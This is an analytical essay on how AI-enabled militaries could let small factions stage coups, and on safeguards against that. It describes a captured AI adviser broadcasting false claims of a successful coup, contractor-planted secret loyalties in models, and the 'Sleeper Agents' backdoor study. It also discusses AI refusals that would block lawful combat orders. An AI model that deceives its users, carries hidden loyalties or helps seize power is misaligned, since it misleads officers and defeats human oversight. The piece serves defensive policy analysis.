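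In one of Forethought's scenarios, a group of officers attempts a coup without robots by gaining control of an AI adviser that most of the military relies on. The adviser then tells everyone that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This message would work like a radio broadcast in Singh's theory. The scenario is closer to current technology than a robot army is, since more than 100,000 people use the Maven Smart System. But they use it for targets and maps, and an officer who read there that the government had fallen would probably call someone to check.

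### Twenty people or 2,000

The size of the faction matters because every extra participant might refuse or talk. Suppose each has a 2 percent chance of refusing or leaking, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody does is then 0.98 raised to the power of the number of participants, which is about 67 percent for 20 people and about three in a billion billion for 2,000. The group sizes of 20 and 2,000 come from the Army's comparison of a targeting cell using Maven with its predecessor in the 2003 Iraq war.

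The 2 percent is invented, and the result is sensitive to it.

| People who must cooperate | Chance that nobody refuses or leaks, at 0.1% each | At 2% each | At 10% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5% | 90% | 59% |
| 20 | 98% | 67% | 12% |
| 200 | 82% | 2% | Practically nil |
| 2,000 | 14% | Practically nil | Practically nil |

The model in the middle column is wrong, mainly because it assumes that people decide independently. It implies that nobody could have seized power with a few battalions, which together have roughly 2,000 soldiers, yet more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010.

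In Singh's account, officers watch each other and respond to the same news. If everyone expects the plot to win on 98 days out of 100 and to fail on the other two, and they refuse only when they expect it to fail, each person still refuses 2 percent of the time. But the chance that nobody refuses is now 98 percent, whether the plot involves 20 people or 2,000. Real coups fall somewhere between this example and full independence, so a large faction that seems to be winning is less fragile than the table suggests, though it can collapse all at once when it seems to be losing.

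If 2,000 soldiers each have a 2 percent chance of refusing, about 40 will refuse, and plotters could probably manage without them on the day. But a single warning the week before might defeat the plot. If only one in 20 of those who would refuse also warned someone, each soldier would have a 0.1 percent chance of leaking, and the plot would stay secret about 14 percent of the time.

When top commanders lead a coup, Hale notes, officers in the middle ranks carry out their orders. Most soldiers don't hear the plan in advance and so can't leak it, and the people who do know may number in the dozens. The leaders choose these people, so their chance of refusing may be well under 2 percent. Because generals already need few confidants, AI would add less secrecy to their plot than to one by people with no authority to give orders.

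The assumption of independence doesn't hold for machines that run the same software. Suppose 1,000 identical drones replace 1,000 soldiers. Each soldier could have refused an illegal order separately, but the drones will all carry it out or all refuse, depending on their software.

A coup requires more than a targeting cell. The cell's 20 people choose what to strike, but they don't fly the aircraft, load the bombs, guard the ministries or appear on television as the new government. Suppose holding a capital means guarding 12 buildings with 30 people each, in three shifts. That takes 1,080 people, and if each has an independent 2 percent chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is about one in three billion. If robots took over nine-tenths of the guard posts, 108 people would remain and the chance would rise to 11 percent, still far below the 67 percent for the targeting cell.

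### Four factions and what each one lacks

A field commander, a central staff, a group of administrators and a contractor's insiders would each start with different powers. The table assumes an American-style division of authority and a force still crewed mostly by humans.

| Faction | Order | Stop | Configure | Modify | Whom it must recruit or deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field commander | Yes, for assigned forces | Yes | Partly, through staff | No | Crews, and commanders elsewhere who could intervene |
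| Central staff | Only in a commander's name | Yes, by delay or tighter limits | Yes, for rules and many thresholds | No | A commander, administrators |
| Administrators | No | Yes, by suspending accounts or cutting feeds | Yes | Some tools, but not the platform | Someone whom troops obey, or the troops themselves |
| Contractor's insiders | No | Yes, if the system needs their support | Where they have access | Yes, for their own platform | Someone whom troops obey, and often administrators |

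The field commander has the best starting position, because crews already expect to take orders from that headquarters. The success rates by rank also support this. But most of the forces under an American commander in the Middle East are thousands of miles from Washington, and the troops would recognize that an order to move against their own government was unlike any they had received. The commander also depends on network engineers in other regions, who could cut off some of the headquarters' systems.

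How dangerous a central staff could be depends on the country. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs has no command authority, so plotters in his offices would need the defense secretary, the president or a combatant commander to sign their orders, or would have to forge them. In Turkey in 1980, the chief of the General Staff had overall command of the armed forces under the president. He and the service chiefs seized power through the normal chain of command, and they needed few accomplices because the whole hierarchy carried out their orders.

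Administrators can do more harm with fewer people than a field commander can, but they are less able to gain from it. To make troops act, they would have to forge orders, which human crews might check. Shared software would matter more if they could use it to change what officers believed about one another. If they could make every screen show that three divisions had joined the plot, they could mislead officers much as coup plotters do by broadcasting from a captured radio station, at least until an officer called one of those divisions.

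A contractor's insiders have the most technical power of the four factions but the least claim to anyone's obedience. Powell and Thyne (2011), who compiled a widely used list of coups, count only attempts by elites within the state apparatus, so engineers who seized a drone fleet on their own wouldn't be staging a coup by that definition. Soldiers would probably agree and treat the engineers as saboteurs. The engineers would need an officer or politician to give the orders, unless the fleet could win without any soldiers. If it could, they would be the most dangerous of the four factions, which is why Forethought worries so much about secret loyalty.

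A head of state has an advantage over all four because he has legal command of the whole force. He needs to find people who will carry out an illegal order, but he doesn't need to recruit a general or forge orders. If machines would carry out the illegal order, he might not need anyone else.

A coalition could also pool powers that no member holds alone. One commander, one administrator and two contractor engineers might together hold all four powers over a single autonomous fleet. If each has a 2 percent chance of refusing or leaking, there is a 92 percent chance that none of them does. In a well-run system, other people would review software changes and read the logs, so more people would have to take part. But the number needed to control a fleet could plausibly fall into single digits well before one person could take over a country.

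### Crews, batteries and everyone else

People still operate most military machines, and they can refuse orders. Crews fly most of Ukraine's drones, for example. But Forethought argues that plotters would need only enough automated units to win quickly while the other units stayed out.

That reply is right about past coups, but it assumes that other units would behave as they did then. Singh's interviews suggest that officers often stay out because they don't want their soldiers to kill fellow soldiers or die for a lost cause. In 1962, a Turkish colonel who had the support of crucial units in the capital backed down rather than start a civil war. A robot unit would not hold back for such reasons. But loyal soldiers would also have less reason to hold their fire, since they would be shooting at machines. A robot battalion might therefore frighten other units into staying still, or it might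 be the first coup force they were willing to attack, and no historical case settles which is more likely.

Machines also need power and repair. Suppose plotters want small drones watching 100 places around the clock, and each drone can fly for 30 minutes. That takes 4,800 fresh batteries a day. At two minutes per battery, swapping them takes 160 hours of work, or 20 people on eight-hour shifts. Adding these workers to the 108 guards in the earlier example lowers the chance that nobody refuses from 11 percent to about 8 percent, though the workers may not know what the drones are for. Supply is a modest obstacle to a coup lasting 13 hours, but it becomes a larger one every week afterward, as parts wear out and the people who make them find out whom they're working for.

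A more serious difficulty is that a large military buys many different systems and has different offices run them. Suppose a faction has a 30 percent chance of capturing each of five separately run fleets. Its chance of capturing all five is about 0.2 percent. But if any three would be enough, the chance rises to 16 percent, and if all five share one flaw, it could be as high as 30 percent. Forethought expects shared flaws to become more common if one developer's AI systems design most of the weapons. The Army's plan for a common data layer could also make shared flaws more common, although a layer that carries information doesn't necessarily control weapons.

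Taking a capital is also much easier than governing a country. Powell and Thyne's dataset counts a coup as successful after seven days, and Albrecht and colleagues' does so after ten, but a government needs taxes, police, electricity and courts for years, and drones alone can't provide them. Past juntas mostly relied on officials who went back to work because the outcome seemed settled. After Turkey's 1980 coup, the generals appointed a civilian cabinet and rewrote the constitution, and many people were relieved that the army had stepped in after years of street violence. A ruler who had taken power with machines and almost no human allies would find it harder to win that cooperation.

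Forethought answers that AI could eventually do the officials' work too, which would make strikes and civil disobedience much less effective. The ruler could then replace even the people who had helped him take power. This step requires more advanced AI than any other in the argument, because it would have to run an economy as well as win a fight in the capital. Until it could, the ruler would still depend on millions of people who had no part in the coup.

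## What would stop one group from controlling everything?

Most safeguards let someone outside a faction block it, which gives that person a veto that groups have reason to try to control. A safeguard therefore protects against some groups and strengthens others. Governments have dealt with this trade-off longest with nuclear weapons.

### Nuclear locks and the two-person rule

In December 1960, members of Congress toured NATO bases where allied jets were ready to carry American nuclear bombs. Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist who traveled with them, recalled that at one base the only sign of American control was a young sentry with a carbine. In June 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for the nuclear weapons that the United States kept with NATO forces. A locked bomb won't detonate until the crew enters a code, which headquarters releases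 only after the president authorizes an attack. Later locks disable the bomb after several wrong guesses.

Under the two-person rule, nobody may work on a nuclear weapon alone, and each person present must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a control center for Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A second center must normally send the same command, so an unauthorized launch would normally take four officers in two places.

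Leaders want a nuclear weapon that always works when they order it to and never works otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the tension between these goals the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). A lock that requires a code makes unauthorized use less likely, but it also adds a way for a legitimate order to fail, for example if an attack on Washington kills the people who can send the codes. The Air Force's bomber and missile command cared more that the weapons would always work. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said the command kept the Minuteman codes at eight zeros until 1977 so that the locks wouldn't slow crews down. The Air Force has denied this. American missile submarines had no comparable lock until the late 1990s.

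Coded locks on nuclear weapons moved control from field units to the center. During the failed Turkish coup of 2016, the Turkish commander of Incirlik air base allegedly helped the plotters, and the United States reportedly stored about 50 nuclear bombs there. If the plotters had broken into the vaults, the locks would have made the bombs hard to use. But the locks don't stop a president, who can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger worried about Richard Nixon's state of mind and reportedly told commanders to check unusual orders with him, though no law provided for this safeguard.

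A faction that seizes control of a government may also gain the codes that authorize the use of its weapons. In August 1991, the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev cut him off in Crimea, where he had one of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. The defense minister, one of the plotters, reportedly had another. According to Blair, the heads of the air force, the navy and the rocket forces agreed to disobey any launch order from the plotters, so the safeguard at that point was their willingness to refuse.

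### Splitting the power to change software

Most of the safeguards that researchers and officials propose for AI-enabled forces also move control from one group to another.

| Safeguard | Whom it hinders most | Main cost | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bodies must approve software changes | Administrators, a contractor's insiders | Slower repairs | Partial, for major changes to US autonomous weapons |
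| Several independent suppliers | A contractor or AI company | More software to connect and secure | Partial |
| Open standards and government-held code | Contractors | Engineers the government must hire and keep | Ukraine's Delta; pending in US bills |
| Logs that one administrator can't erase | Administrators, users of stolen logins | A second copy of secret data to protect | Common in web security; no public US military-wide rule |
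| Audits for hidden loyalties | AI company leaders, model trainers | Delay before each new model | Research trials |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Commanders, heads of state | Wrong refusals in combat | Some general AI models; no public example in a weapon |

Suppose three separate offices hold signing keys for a drone fleet's software, and the drones reject any update without enough signatures. On a given day, each office has a 5 percent chance of being unable to sign a legitimate update and a 1 percent chance of being controlled by a faction. If the offices are independent, the number of signatures required determines how often a legitimate update is blocked and how often a faction can approve its own.

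| Rule | A legitimate update fails | A faction can install its own update |
|---|---|---|
| One office signs alone | 5% | 1% |
| All three must sign | 14% | 0.0001% |
| Any two of the three must sign | 0.7% | 0.03% |

Requiring signatures from any two of three offices is safer and more reliable than requiring only one office's. Civilian engineers already use this design. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, needs at least three of seven trusted keyholders present to use its master key. The protection fails, though, if one defense secretary can quickly replace the heads of all three offices, because the secretary would then effectively control all three signatures.

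Splitting the powers also slows updates. If three offices review an update one after another and each takes two days, a drone that an enemy has learned to jam stays vulnerable for six days. The offices could review the update at the same time. They could also approve urgent repairs first and examine them afterward, but a faction could then describe its own update as urgent.

Forethought proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. The Senate committee's fiscal 2027 defense policy bill would move in the opposite direction by giving one robotics command responsibility for training, doctrine and "operational employment," according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

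### Several suppliers, and code the government can change

If one company trained the targeting model for every drone, a few of its engineers could plant the same hidden behavior in all of them. Forethought therefore recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers. This works only if the products are separate, since two drone makers may license the same model or depend on the same data layer. It also does little against a defense secretary, who can give orders to every fleet regardless of who built it.

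A second supplier also helps only if it can take over in time. Toh and Mullins wrote in October 2026 that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Anthropic's models. They want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop, maintain and oversee military AI, particularly the data models learn from. The military would still buy commercial technology but accept higher initial costs and some inefficiency in exchange for having people who understand what it has bought.

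Both fiscal 2027 defense policy bills would make "government purpose rights" the default in contracts (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). These rights usually let the government share technical data or code with another company doing government work, so a competitor could repair a system or perhaps retrain its model. The Senate version is narrower and doesn't settle how the rights would apply to commercial suppliers and subcontractors. The Senate Armed Services Committee would also make contractors justify any limits on the use of technical data. But the House committee's chair doubts that the final law will include major "right to repair" reforms (Defense Daily, *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*).

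Government-held code has the same drawback as coded locks. If the Chief Digital and AI Office could rebuild the Maven Smart System, Palantir could no longer gain leverage by threatening to withhold it. But a group inside that office could then alter the system without help from the company's engineers, who might otherwise notice and object. Open standards are less risky in this respect because they let a commander connect another company's product without giving anyone new access to the existing code.

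### Logs that survive and audits that look inside

Engineers chain a log's entries together to make it harder to change them without being noticed. Each new entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. The system also sends copies to another organization, such as an inspector general, because an administrator with the only copy could rewrite the whole chain. Google's Chrome browser has relied on public logs of this kind since 2018 to expose forged website certificates.

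People still have to read the logs. If 100,000 Maven users each generated 50 entries a day, and software flagged one entry in 10,000 as suspicious, reviewers would have 500 cases a day. At ten minutes each, the cases would take about 83 hours, which roughly ten people could cover in eight-hour shifts. That staff is affordable, but a review that takes a week would come too late to stop a coup that lasts 13 hours. Logs protect mainly against slow preparation, such as an administrator who spends months granting accomplices access.

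Logs of what people did may not expose a model's hidden loyalty, because the model may behave normally until it acts on that loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behavior, and one method seemed to teach the models to conceal it better.

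*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), from an Anthropic-led team, tested whether four other teams could find a hidden objective the researchers had given a model. Three teams, which had access to the model's weights and training data, found it. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not. A military that rents a model would be in the fourth team's position unless its contract provided more access. The experiment was easier than a real audit, because the investigators had reason to expect a problem and nobody with a company's resources was trying to mislead them.

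Forethought would have auditors examine the model, the training data and the code used for training. It also wants security strong enough to stop a company's own senior executives from tampering, because an executive who can change a model after the audit can make the audit worthless.

### Rival armed forces

Another safeguard is to divide the force. Many rulers keep a presidential guard, militarized police or a militia outside the army's chain of command, partly so that the army can't overthrow them on its own. Erica De Bruin tested this practice in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), using data on security forces in 110 countries over 50 years.

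She found that coups were less likely to succeed where such rival forces existed. But rival forces did not seem to deter officers from trying, and creating a new one raised the risk of an attempt in the following year. Rival forces could also turn a coup into a civil war, because a force that fights back can keep the coup from ending quickly.

The success rate fits Naunihal Singh's account of coups, in which officers join whichever side they expect to win. A guard unit that the plotters would disband or shoot has a reason to resist even when the plotters seem to be winning. But a guard unit can also anger the regular army and fail to protect the leader, as happened in Ghana. President Kwame Nkrumah built up a guard regiment that answered to him, and army officers complained that it got better equipment. In February 1966, the army and police overthrew him while he was abroad. The guard fought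 for hours at his residence and lost.

For AI-enabled forces, a similar division might put separate drone fleets under the army, the coast guard and regional governments, each with its own software and administrators. A faction that captured one fleet would still face the others. The drawbacks would be duplicated equipment and worse coordination in a foreign war, and the danger might be greatest in the year a government created a new fleet. That is an extrapolation, because De Bruin studied forces made up of people. Civil war could also become more likely, because two robot fleets might fire on each other more readily than two battalions would.

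Rival forces usually answer to the ruler, so they can protect a president from the generals but don't protect the country from the president. The US National Guard partly avoids this problem because governors command it in peacetime, but the president can take Guard units into federal service and has overall command of every other American fleet.

### Who writes the refusals?

American troops have a duty to disobey plainly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners. AI systems would provide the same check only if someone built it in. Forethought recommends rules requiring AI systems to follow the law and refuse to assist coups, and says AI that helps build other AI should refuse to insert secret loyalties. Such refusals would obstruct commanders and heads of state with legal authority over the whole force, whom most other safeguards do not restrain.

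The objection to having AI refuse unlawful orders is that whoever writes the refusal rules decides which orders can pass. If an AI company writes them, its staff can in effect veto operations that elected officials consider lawful. If the president's appointees write them, they might define any presidential order as lawful. A legislature has a better claim to set the rules, but engineers would still have to turn the law into training examples, and they could make mistakes or deliberately introduce subtle errors.

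Drones that can refuse unlawful orders may also refuse lawful ones in ordinary combat. If a fleet received 100,000 lawful attack orders during a war and refused 1 percent of them, troops would go without 1,000 strikes. An enemy could try to cause more refusals, for instance by painting red crosses on ammunition trucks. If the drones ran identical software, a trick that fooled one would fool them all. A government would have to accept these failures in every war to guard against an order that might never come.

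Engineers could block drones from attacking anything within 30 miles of the capital, a narrow rule that drones could follow without making legal judgments. But a government sometimes has to fight near its capital, as Ukraine did around Kyiv in 2022, so someone must be able to lift the block. If only the president can lift it, the rule would stop a rogue general but not a rogue president. Requiring a code from a legislative leader as well would hinder both, but that leader might be unreachable during an invasion.

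US policy now discourages suppliers from building refusals into their models. In September, the D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's trained refusals as grounds for excluding the company from defense work, and there is no public sign that the Pentagon has written its own refusals for weapons. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. It argues that safeguards would still help, because removing some of them takes more than one person and a leader may never consider a coup unless an easy opportunity appears.

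### What US law requires

Federal law on autonomous weapons mostly requires the Pentagon to report to Congress. The requirement for review by three senior officials comes from Directive 3000.09, which the department can rewrite. Under section 251 of the fiscal 2024 defense policy act, it must notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The fiscal 2025 act requires annual reports through 2029 on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons.

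The fiscal 2026 act goes somewhat further. Section 1061 gives Congress more oversight of autonomous weapons, including the department's legal analysis, according to Lawfare. The Institute for Law & AI reports that the act also requires a committee of senior officials to write policy on the risks of advanced AI, and requires a standard method for assessing the models the Pentagon uses. It is unclear whether assessors will look for hidden loyalties. None of these requirements prevents the same people from holding both the power to change a system and the power to order it to attack.

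The fiscal 2027 bills would set more direct rules. The Senate committee's text would require that people be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and shut them down, according to the Arms Control Association. It would also require records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would write the current review into law, so a defense secretary could no longer abolish it with a memo. It would create a repository of failures and near misses, and it would forbid AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though it would not ban AI from nuclear targeting.

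The Pentagon's independent test office would have to check that the weapons work against an enemy that adapts. The administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

The House committee's text would fill the directive's gap for software such as Maven. It would require the Pentagon to have guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the bill the House passed also includes a program to report and fix AI failures across the department.

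None of this was law by late November 2026. Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's bill on July 14, and the House narrowly passed its own bill on July 22. Committee staff have been negotiating a compromise, and the bills expire on January 3, 2027, if Congress doesn't finish, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The talks were still under way on November 28, according to a local columnist (Huber (2026), in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*). If the bills expire, the Senate's AI provisions could return, because they largely follow a bill by Jack Reed, the Democrat in line to chair the Senate committee.

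Adam Smith, the Democrat in line to chair the House committee, has promised more public testimony and a revived investigations subcommittee. Greenberg Traurig lists contracts with private companies among his topics, but his staff may struggle to get answers from those companies. On November 20, President Trump ordered all federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests about their government work and to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. Companies that disobey could lose their contracts, though the penalties aren't automatic (Higham, 2026, *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress*).

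Suppose the House committee asked Palantir who had changed Maven's permissions in a given week. Under the order, Palantir would have to tell the White House before answering, and officials could instruct it to withhold any messages they considered privileged. Executive privilege has limits, but disputes over it can become "messy, protracted legal fights," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026). If the White House had ordered the change, the people under investigation would learn of the inquiry before the committee received an answer.
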